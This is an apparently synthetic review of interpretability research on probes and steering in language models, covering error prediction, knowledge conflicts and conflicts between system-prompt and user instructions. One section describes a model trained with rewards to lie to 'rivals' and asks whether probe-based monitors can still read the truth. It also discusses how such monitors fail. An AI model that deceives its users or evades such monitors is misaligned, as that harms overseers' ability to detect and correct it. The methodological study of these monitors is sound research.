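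The choice of baseline matters a great deal in studies of mathematical reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used the first step of a model's written reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be wrong. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a word-based classifier. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the model conceals what it knows about its errors.

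*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, October 2026) set a harder test. Two Qwen3 models attempted 35,854 difficult problems, usually four times each, and a probe predicted from the activations whether each answer was right. All attempts at the same problem were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing problems. The researchers compared it with a predictor that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. They decided in advance that the probe had to score at least 0.05 higher.

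| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe was better than the decision trees, but by less than the required margin. If the baseline had been logistic regression on the same eleven features, the probe would have beaten it by 0.059 and 0.071, and the paper could have reported a success. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the activations did contain information that the text features lacked.

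Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the model from various points in its reasoning to find the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. In the 4B model, a probe trained on these steps came within two steps of the right one 46.3% of the time. A rule that always picked the same relative position, late in the reasoning, was as close 46.9% of the time, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. A better probe might still succeed, because the labels came from only a few restarts per step, and in about half of the attempts the activation used for the last step came from an earlier one.

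### When two labels fit the training data equally well

Sometimes the property of interest coincides with another property in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) built such a case with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

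The true bit and the game's prescribed answer are always the same on ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone running a real monitor may not have. The prompt also states the truth, so this probe may just be reading a copy of it.

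Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts about how to treat rivals. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained on another prompt and used without retraining scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. The model's weights were the same throughout, so most of the apparent variation came from the retraining.

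Conflict probes have the same ambiguity. If the model follows the document in every conflicting prompt in the probe's training set, then "a conflict is present" and "the answer will contradict what the model learned" describe the same prompts, and the probe could be detecting either. The training set also needs conflicting prompts in which the model answers from its own knowledge.

### Detecting, steering and needing

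Even a correctly named direction can support three different claims. For a direction w of length 1 and an activation h, the tests are:

- Detection: does the score w·h predict the label?
- Steering: does the output change as intended when h becomes h + a·w, for some strength a?
- Ablation: does the behavior weaken when h becomes h − (w·h)w, which removes the direction?

A direction that detects a property does not necessarily steer the model as expected. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two groups separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers suspect that it reflected differences in the structure of the prompts.

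Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three models:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), rescaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives nearly the full covariance correction, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. To compare directions fairly, the researchers set the steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance within the groups, while steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. The best detector for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, though the best detector for sentiment steered about as well. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a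 large effect on later computation. This substantially improved steering, and median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Steering experiments need random directions as controls, because almost any change to the activations can alter an undecided model's answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text, so most of the increase was specific to the direction. Among errors where the model had produced the right answer in another sample, steering towards "unknown" corrected 3–11% and random directions corrected 6–9%, so the corrections did not appear to be specific to the direction.

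The model's text also has to remain coherent under steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model to include more or fewer social events in its stories. A story with no events counted as having no social events, so steering that turned the output into nonsense would have looked like a success at producing fewer. They therefore recorded text quality as well. When Yuan and colleagues blended activations from correct solutions half-and-half into new attempts, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0% and its output became incoherent. They take this as evidence that the error signal plays no causal role, but an intervention that breaks the model provides little evidence either way. Their gentler steering experiments, which improved accuracy by at most four percentage points, are better evidence.

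Successful steering does not show that the model normally needs the direction, because a strong push can take activations far outside their usual range. Anthropic's researchers, for example, set Claude's "inner conflict" latent to twice its maximum. Removing the direction, called ablation, tests more directly whether the model needs it. When Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction for giving in from Qwen2.5 7B, the model abandoned correct answers 4.8 percentage points less often, a relative drop of about a quarter. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose direction had also passed their tests, removal had no detectable effect. They conclude that stronger probes are more likely to find directions the model uses, which is plausible but rests on three models. For the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose direction had failed the tests, the interval runs from a 5.9-point decrease to a 2.1-point increase,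 so the effect could be as large as in Qwen2.5 7B.

A null result from ablation can also mean that the information survived elsewhere. In a simple example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly. Behavior doesn't change if later layers use the second copy, even though the model depends on y, but it collapses if they use the first, even though y is still available.

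In small models that tracked brackets or whether a count was odd or even, Jiang found that probes retrained after ablation were as accurate as before. He then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy this way, but less than 3% when he removed equally many random directions. Retraining the probe after an ablation takes little compute and shows whether the information is gone, at least in linear form.

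### Signals the model does not use

Much of this may not matter for a monitor. Yuan and colleagues compare their error signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. Probes can be useful in this way. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes clearly beat a classifier based on word statistics, and combining a probe with a language model as a second monitor often worked better than using either alone.

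This reply is right about steering and ablation, but a monitor still has to pass the other checks. If prompt length predicts conflicts equally well, an operator can count tokens instead, and either method will fail once long prompts without conflicts arrive. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a signal helps with a particular decision. Yuan and colleagues' probe for wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one model, but when used to choose among 12 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct answer only 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. The high AUROC probably came largely from telling hard problems from easy ones. On 18 problems the model solved only some of the time, wrong attempts scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores follow bell curves.

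## Do activations show that a text contradicts the model's knowledge or another text?

The standard evidence that activations show such contradictions comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their probes were about 90% accurate at distinguishing passages that contradicted what Llama 3 8B had learned from passages that supported it. Whether a passage conflicts with the model's knowledge depends on what the model learned, so the researchers first had to find out what it would answer without any passage.

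### The original experiment

They asked the model each question without a passage, in a closed-book test, and treated the answer as what it remembered. They then put each question in two prompts, one with a passage supporting the remembered answer and one with a passage supporting a different answer. Every prompt included the same worked examples to fix the answer format. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the final position.

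In the first layers, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy began to rise at about layer 8, peaked at layer 14 of 32, and then fell slightly. After layer 14, probes trained on what the attention and feed-forward components add to the residual stream did clearly worse than probes trained on the stream itself, so the later layers probably carry the information forward without adding much to it. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

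Separate probes detected which source the model would follow, and worked best at slightly later layers than the probes for conflict. The choice was also detectable without a trained probe. From about layer 20 to layer 30, the activations were more skewed when the model was going to follow the passage, with a few values much larger than the rest. The overall size of the activations hardly differed.

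### Conflict, or just an odd passage?

The probe's labels record which passage a prompt contained, so predicting them doesn't necessarily mean detecting conflict. The main results use NQSwap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with another name. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize this method because it leaves the surrounding text unchanged and produces shallow contradictions. A passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia but goes on to describe Canberra's lake and parliament would seem odd even to a reader who didn't know the capital. The probe may have learned to recognize this oddness rather than a conflict with the model's knowledge.

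The table shows how the two explanations could come apart.

| Passage says | Model remembers | Altered text? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (original) | Canberra | No | No |
| Sydney (altered) | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra (original) | Sydney, by mistake | No | Yes |
| Sydney (altered) | Nothing | Yes | No |

If a dataset contains only original and altered passages about facts the model remembers correctly, a detector of altered text and a detector of conflict get the same score. A conflict detector should also flag the original passage when the model is mistaken, and should not flag the altered passage when the model remembers nothing about the fact.

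Zhao and colleagues used different questions in the training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing questions. They paired each question with both kinds of passage, so the probe could not infer the label from the topic. They also trained every probe 20 times with different random seeds and found similar patterns on two more datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA. The counterevidence in ConflictQA is a coherent passage, which makes a stray name a less likely explanation there. But a coherent false passage can still be less plausible than a true one, and none of these controls separates implausibility from conflict. The chance-level results in the first layers don't separate them either, because a model has to process a passage before it can represent either one.

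Cases in which the model remembers nothing are easy to find. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and on questions about athletes, books, companies and languages. When the prompt contained no false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it may have had no competing answer. This is a good reason to run the closed-book test, and the same questions could also serve as the control specified in the table.

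### Steering the choice between memory and text

If the activations contain information about which source the model will follow, changing them might change which one it follows. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SpARE, a method that uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

They ran the model on conflicting prompts and grouped the prompts by whether the answer followed the passage or the model's memory. For each latent, they measured mutual information, which is how much its activation strength reveals about which source the answer followed. They kept the most informative latents and assigned each to "context" or "memory", depending on which group of prompts activated it more strongly on average. In Gemma 2 9B, they kept fewer than 0.05% of the latents in the edited layers.

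To push the model towards its memory, SpARE computes two amounts from the current strength fᵢ of each selected latent:

removed from a context latent = min(fᵢ, its average when the answer follows the passage)

added to a memory latent = max(its average when the answer follows memory − fᵢ, 0)

To push towards the model's memory, the method multiplies each amount by the latent's direction, then adds the results for the memory latents to the activation and subtracts those for the context latents. It scales both by a chosen strength (2 for Llama 3 8B). To push towards the passage, it adds the context results and subtracts the memory results. The method edits the original activation because replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction lost so much information that accuracy fell almost to zero.

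The table shows the share of answers on NQSwap that exactly matched the target. Every test prompt contained a conflict.

| Model | Answers from memory, before and after steering towards memory | Answers from the passage, before and after steering towards the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% → 43.8% | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |

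Steering towards the passage worked better than steering towards memory, which produced the remembered answer less than half the time. In Llama 3 8B, adding a difference in means produced the remembered answer only 37.9% of the time and the passage's answer only 51.9%. SpARE edited four layers of this model, so its advantage may not come entirely from the latents. Showing the model worked examples of the desired choice reached 43.7% and 73.4%, not far behind SpARE.

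When the researchers only removed latents, the model never gave either answer. They take this as a sign that the removal suppresses the original behavior, but the edit may simply have left the model unable to answer.

In the SpARE experiments, steering Llama 3 8B towards memory at layer 15 immediately made it harder for the conflict probe to distinguish conflicting prompts from supporting ones, and steering towards the passage made it easier. The passages were the same throughout, so the probe's score doesn't depend only on the text. It also seems to depend on which source the model is going to follow. If this also happens without steering, a monitor could miss conflicts in which the model is about to ignore the document, which may be the ones an operator most wants to catch.

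Whether a model answers from memory or from a false statement in its prompt depends on the rest of the prompt. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, rewording the question while keeping the same false statement changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting a paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some models from other families, the same paragraph lowered this share by as much as 39 points. A probe that predicts which source the answer will follow for one prompt template therefore needs to be tested again on every other template.

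### When the supplied texts disagree with each other

Two documents can conflict even if the model remembers nothing about their subject. Yang and colleagues built ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples of such conflicts in six categories. About 70% of the samples keep their original text from existing datasets, and GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates for the rest. For each category, the researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish samples with a conflict from versions without one.

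| Type | Example | Where the signal appears | Activations, compared with the consistent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A researcher's university at two different dates | Early layers | More concentrated |
| Ambiguity | A musician and a rugby player, both called Peter Cusack | Early layers | More spread out |
| Misinformation | A correct finding about a drug and false rebuttals | Later layers | Similar |
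| Inferential | Premises that lead to different conclusions | Later layers | Similar |
| Granularity | A broad diagnosis and a more specific one | Strong early and late, weaker between | More spread out |
| Perspective | Arguments for and against a longer school day | Strongest in the middle layers | Depends on the layer |

Most types reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed similar trends. Yang and colleagues suggest that early layers can process dates and names because they are explicit cues, while detecting misinformation and faulty inference requires knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

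However, two of the six types contain no contradiction. The two Peter Cusacks are different people, and a broad diagnosis is compatible with a specific one. A probe that detects these cases must detect something wider than contradiction, perhaps that the documents don't lead to a single answer.

A second problem is that the researchers made the consistent versions mostly by deleting evidence, for example by keeping only the documents about one Peter Cusack. The consistent prompts are therefore probably shorter, and the probe could partly be detecting length or the number of documents. Temporal samples contain only 2.3 pieces of evidence on average, so many of their consistent versions must consist of a single document. In some of the misinformation and inferential samples, GPT-5 wrote the deleted text, so the probe could have learned to detect GPT-5's style.

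Length is unlikely to explain everything, though. The perspective samples come from two sources, and the same deletion rule applies to both. The AUROC was high across the layers for Perspectrum, whose sentences openly support or oppose a claim, but stayed near chance for AllSides, whose news articles present the same event with different emphasis. A probe that detected only the number of documents should have succeeded on both. The AllSides result also shows a serious limit of the signal, because documents in real searches often disagree through emphasis and selection.

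The last column of the table comes from an analysis of how the activations vary within each group:

energy ratio = variance along the ten strongest directions / total variance

Yang and colleagues subtracted the ratio for consistent samples from the ratio for conflicting ones. They interpret the differences as a sign that the model uses a different geometry for each type of conflict. But the ratio describes how much the samples in a group differ from one another, not how conflicting samples differ from consistent ones. Prompts about two unrelated people contain more varied material than prompts about one, so their activations may spread out for that reason alone.

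Being able to read a conflict from the model's activations did not guarantee that the model would answer well. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 19.5% of the temporal questions correctly, 24.8% of the inferential ones and 27.5% of those with misinformation. One reason may be that it relied heavily on the first document, which accounted for 69% of the documents' measured influence on summaries about people with the same name. After the researchers shuffled the documents, the first position still accounted for 59%.

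They therefore averaged the model's activations for documents supplied one at a time and steered its activation for the combined prompt towards this average. Accuracy on temporal questions rose to 38.7%. This improvement does not show that the model uses what the conflict probes detect, because the steering direction represents a more even use of the documents rather than the presence of a conflict.

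### Conflicts that arise while the model is answering

All the probes so far read one activation per prompt, but when a model writes out its reasoning, a conflict may appear hundreds of tokens later, or never. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a conflict in the input from one that is active at a particular step. They collected more than 7,500 responses from three models that process images and text. Each problem contained one kind of conflict: image against text, image against learned knowledge, or text against learned knowledge. A language model then marked where in the written reasoning a conflict was active. It marked at least one such passage in 78–90% of the responses, depending on which model wrote them.

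A probe classified each token as conflict-free or as one of the three kinds of conflict. It correctly labeled 88.7% of the conflict-free tokens but missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens, including 67.1% of those where an image contradicted learned knowledge. About one token in twenty belonged to a conflict, so these figures imply that roughly four out of five tokens flagged as conflicts would be conflict-free.

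Results were much better for whole passages: linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.932 to 0.988 when the researchers took the highest score within each marked passage. But the annotation supplied the passage boundaries, which a monitor running during generation would have to find itself. The annotating model also worked from the written output, so some of the signal may only reflect phrases in which the probed model openly notes a discrepancy. Comparing the probes with a classifier that uses only the same text would show how much the activations add.

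The signals were strongest in the middle to late layers, at around layer 20 in the two 7-billion-parameter models and layer 39 in the 11-billion-parameter one. The researchers counted how often the probe detected each kind of conflict over a whole response, and from these counts they could often tell which kind the input contained. In two of the models, this method identified every conflict between text and learned knowledge. But those problems don't depend on an image and the others do, so the probe may have recognized the kind of task instead of the conflict.

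Contradictions within a model's own knowledge appear later still. *Where Knowledge Collides* created such contradictions by training four existing models further on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data contained two versions of the biography, which gave different universities or employers. A second copy of each model was trained on only one version.

The researchers then used the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate activation into next-token probabilities as if it were from the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both twins' predictions became steadily more certain until layer 40. After that, the twin with consistent data kept converging on a single answer, while the other twin's predictions became less certain as the second answer gained probability. The twins of the other three models also diverged only in the final layers.

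Comparing the model with its twin is a strong control because both models get the same prompt and differ only in their training data. But the comparison shows competition between two possible answers, which is not necessarily a separate signal that a conflict exists. The logit lens shows only information that the model could already express as a next word, and it is less reliable in early layers, so it could have missed an earlier sign of the contradiction.

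To find out what determines which answer the model gives, the researchers copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the consistent version into the conflicted one. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing 30 heads chosen separately for each fact flipped about 80% of the answers about invented people. Replacing the 27 heads that mattered for at least half of the facts flipped only 47% of those answers, and 29% of the answers about real-world facts. The researchers conclude that models probably have no general circuit for resolving conflicts, and that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and the stronger one determines the answer. They acknowledge that their search for shared heads was coarse.

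### Using conflict probes on other material

These probes have an obvious use in retrieval systems, which look up documents and add them to the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes one such system, ProbeRAG, which splits the retrieved text into single statements, discards those irrelevant to the question, and passes each remaining one through the model. A small neural network uses the activations to classify whether the statement conflicts with what the model learned. The system then marks the conflicting statements, and the researchers fine-tune the model to pay more attention to them.

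The probes were trained on MQuAKE, a dataset of facts before and after an edit. On new MQuAKE examples, the probes for three models were right 97–98% of the time. Their accuracy was 80–89% on three question-answering benchmarks, which means that much of the signal carried over to a different setting.

The probe also improved the system's answers. On the FaithEval benchmark, ProbeRAG with Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It scored 61.7 without a probe and 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, so marking arbitrary statements did not help.

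This probe receives each statement without the question or the model's closed-book answer, and most of its training examples probably contrast a true fact with a false one. It may therefore detect false statements, like the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark trained, rather than conflicts with the model's knowledge. The distinction hardly matters for facts the model knows well, since the model can identify falsehoods only from what it has learned. It matters for documents about recent events or obscure people, where a statement can be surprising without contradicting anything the model has learned.

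A harder test of whether a probe detects conflict in general is to apply it to an entirely different task. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested them on programming prompts. To create the programming conflicts, they asked Llama 3 models to write code, identified a function or operator in the result, and then told the model that Python had removed it, so the conflict concerned something the model would have written anyway.

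Accuracy was mostly close to 50%, which is chance level on this balanced test set. It was higher in some layers, peaking at 80.65% somewhere in layers 18 to 21 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The best result across many layers and three models is partly luck, but a peak across several neighboring layers is less likely to be accidental than a single high value. The researchers conclude that these models have no strong general direction for conflict, although one may begin to emerge in larger models.

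It is not entirely clear what these probes learned to predict. Bae and colleagues describe the label as the source that the answer follows, but they report dataset counts for conflicting and true statements, so the label may instead mark which kind of statement the prompt contains. This second reading fits their results better. The 8-billion-parameter model answered from memory on more than 95% of the prompts about capitals, which leaves few examples of the other choice for training a probe to predict the source. If the label does describe the statement, high accuracy on the capitals dataset alone would be weak evidence that a probe detects conflict, because 79% of the statements in it are conflicting.

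Steering with the transferred direction changed which source the 8-billion-parameter model used in 12.6% of the programming cases, compared with about 3% in the two smaller models. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

### One conflict signal or several?

Probes can tell some kinds of conflict apart, but those kinds could still share a common signal. Suppose a conflict with memory shifts the average activation by (1, 2, 0) and a conflict between documents shifts it by (1, 0, 2). A classifier can distinguish the two kinds from the second and third numbers, even though both raise the first number by 1.

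The same example shows that poor transfer does not rule out a shared component. The difference in means for conflicts with memory is (1, 2, 0). If a probe uses this direction, a conflict with memory raises its score by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while a conflict between documents raises it by only 1 × 1 = 1. With enough noise, the probe would look useless on conflicts between documents. It would be better to train one probe on several kinds of conflict and test it on a kind left out of the training, because training on several kinds would favor whatever they share.

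Still, models seem more likely to have several conflict signals than one. To detect a conflict with memory, a model has to retrieve a fact and compare it with the passage. To detect a conflict between documents, it has to compare two parts of the prompt, which it can do even for facts it never learned. When the contradiction is within its own knowledge, the prompt contains nothing to compare. The signal for conflicts with memory peaks before the middle of Llama 3 8B, while activations for contradictions in the training data diverge only in the last sixth of GPT-2 XL. This difference in depth is consistent with separate signals, but it is only suggestive because the methods and models also differ.

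If different kinds of conflict do share a signal, that signal may only reflect competition between two answers. That would explain why a probe gives similar readings for ambiguous names and conflicts, and why steering the choice of source changes the conflict score. The probe could then also flag a question with two correct answers, and might miss an unresolved contradiction in a document if it doesn't affect the answer. Until someone demonstrates a broader signal, a retrieval system that needs to catch false documents and disagreements between documents should use and test a separate probe for each.

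## Do activations show that instructions conflict?

When two instructions conflict, both are in the prompt. In most experiments, one instruction outranks the other. For example, a developer's system prompt should take precedence over anything the user types later. If the system prompt says "Answer only in English" and the user asks for an answer in French, the model can't obey both.

### Three targets under one name

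Researchers use "conflict detection" for three tasks: detecting that instructions conflict, predicting which one the model will follow, and detecting that the answer broke the higher-ranking one. The table shows how the labels for these tasks differ when the system prompt requires English.

| User's message | Answer | Conflict present? | Winning side | System rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in French." | English | Yes | System | No |
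| "Answer in French." | French | Yes | User | Yes |
| No request about language | English | No | None | No |
| No request about language | French, by mistake | No | None | Yes |

If a model almost always gives in to the user and rarely makes mistakes, only the second and third rows are common, so a detector of conflicts and a detector of broken rules are hard to tell apart.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) and *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which side would win. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector for broken rules. None of the three papers trained a probe to distinguish prompts with a conflict from prompts without one.

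### An early search for an instruction-following direction

The probes that predict which side of a conflict wins grew out of work on single instructions. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) gave four models 100 tasks, each combined with five types of instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords, and used probes to predict whether the answer would comply. At the last token before the answer, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on instruction types left out of training. Using 25 types instead of five did not help.

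Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of compliant answers by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. In the two models that Heo and colleagues examined further, rewording a prompt shifted the activations in a direction closer to the probe's than simplifying the instruction did. The probe's direction may therefore partly reflect how the prompt is worded.

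### Rank and social authority in Llama 3.1 8B

Zeng studied pairs of instructions that contradict each other, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write at most four. The dataset has 120,000 prompts in four settings. In one setting, the system prompt contradicts the user's message. In the other three, both instructions are in the user's message and one has more social authority: a CEO against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority against a minority. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the answer would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one, or neither.

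The probes' AUROC rose steeply through the early layers, leveled off at around layer 10 and then fell slightly. It exceeded 0.89 in all four settings, but a high score is easier to reach here because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one score and some outcomes were much more common than others. For example, if 90% of answers follow the user, 5% follow the system prompt and 5% follow neither, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts these frequencies gets a pooled AUROC of 0.925. The rise across layers is better evidence, since the frequencies are the same at every layer.

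At layer 12, the direction for conflicts between system and user was almost perpendicular to the directions for the three social settings, which were similar to one another. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in separate subspaces. Noise alone would not explain this pattern, because it would be unlikely to make the three social directions similar. But the social settings all put both instructions in one message, and the probes may have detected that shared format.

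Zeng then tried to make the model treat the system prompt as it treats a majority opinion. The steering direction was the average activation for majority conflicts minus the average for system-user conflicts. In one test, the system prompt limited the answer to fewer than five words, while the user wanted more than 30. Steering shortened the answer, which favored the system prompt. When Zeng swapped the instructions, steering still shortened the answer, which now favored the user.

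In another test, either the system prompt or the user asked for the word "like" at least ten times, and the other asked for it less than twice. Under strong steering, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt had asked for many uses, and 339 times when the user had. Zeng interprets such cases as stronger instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction, and reports that steering with random directions of the same length also increased instruction-following. Both observations come from a handful of examples. The answer with 339 uses repeated a phrase until the output ended, so it satisfied the user's request mostly because the model had broken down.

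### Forty-one conflicts in eight models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a larger test from 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, format, tone and word choice, with a program to check each one. They used four conditions:

- A: one instruction in the system prompt, and only a task from the user
- B: one instruction from the user, and no system prompt
- C: opposite instructions in the system prompt and the user's message
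- D: both instructions in the user's message

Each pair also appeared with its sides swapped, so the system prompt demanded "JSON" in some prompts and "plain English" in others. In condition C, the researchers combined five ways of phrasing the system prompt with five ways of phrasing the user's demand. With 50 tasks, this made 114,800 prompts per model.

All eight models followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it. Under conflict, they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time. Condition D shows how much of this comes from rank. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it shared the user's message with its opposite. For Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt only 10% of the time under conflict, the difference was −29 points. The difference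 was clearly positive for three models, clearly negative for three, and almost zero for two.

### Predicting the winner

The probes used only prompts from condition C, with equal numbers of answers that followed the system prompt and answers that followed the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared three directions at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on metadata: which pair the prompt contained, which side was in the system prompt, and how each demand was worded.

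| Predictor of the winning side | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt metadata | none | 0.80 |
| Difference in means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Covariance-corrected difference | 26 | 0.97 |

Shuffling the labels brought accuracy down to about 0.50. The best probe's lead of 17 points over the metadata suggests that the activations contain more than the identity of the instructions. However, the metadata classifier was weaker than it could have been, because it gave each item a separate weight and added the weights up. Suppose a model always prefers prose to JSON and "Hello" to "Greetings", whatever the source of the demand:

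| System prompt | User | Winning side |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Prose | User |
| Prose | JSON | System |
| "Hello" | "Greetings" | System |
| "Greetings" | "Hello" | User |

The system instruction wins half the time for each pair, and half the time whether or not the pair's first-listed side (JSON or "Hello") is in the system prompt. Logistic regression with pair and order as separate inputs therefore learns nothing, although a lookup table that combines them would predict every outcome. The probe could have used such preferences, so part of its lead may come from better use of the same facts.

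Another result suggests that a probe can predict which instruction wins without detecting a conflict. In Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the researchers trained probes at several positions, and each probe was highly accurate when tested at the position it was trained on. One of these positions is the last token of the system prompt, where the model has not yet read the user's message, so the activation can't contain a conflict. A probe there must rely on the system's instruction alone, which may work because some instructions usually win.

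In the late layers, a probe may also be detecting the first word of the answer. By layer 26 of 32, the activation at the end of the prompt contains much of the information that determines the next token, and for several pairs that token shows which instruction the model follows. An answer in JSON starts with a bracket, and the "Hello" and "Greetings" instructions concern only the first word. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses the model's probabilities for the first token would show how much the activations add.

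The best results for the other two models come from tokens in the answer, not the end of the prompt. The Qwen2.5 7B probe scored 0.951 on the last token of the finished answer, and the gpt-oss-20b probe scored 0.930 on the first token. These results confirm that the outcome can be read from activations, but not whether it can be read before the model starts to write.

The probes also transferred badly. When the researchers trained on one category of constraint and tested on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b. Even within a category, it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop, but the drop is also consistent with the pooled probes having gained much of their accuracy by detecting kinds of instruction. Heo and colleagues had found that probes also failed to transfer with single instructions.

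### Why the best detector steers badly

The three methods gave very different directions. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the difference in means and its covariance-corrected version was 0.02, close to the average of about 0.01 for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. It was 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the covariance-corrected version and logistic regression.

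The covariance correction explains most of this. It gives extra weight to combinations of numbers that hardly vary within each group, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues added almost nothing to the covariance matrix to limit this effect. The corrected direction can therefore consist mostly of combinations that differ very little between the two outcomes, unlike the difference in means, which consists of those that differ most.

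The researchers tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with four of the 41 pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". Each pair appeared in both orders, with 96 answers per order. They discarded broken answers before computing how often the model followed the system prompt. Without this filter, one setting appeared to reach 27.6% compliance, even though 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops.

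| Direction added at layer 12 | Answers that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Logistic regression on one pair, at strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four single-pair directions, at strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four single-pair directions, at strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Covariance-corrected difference | 0.156 |

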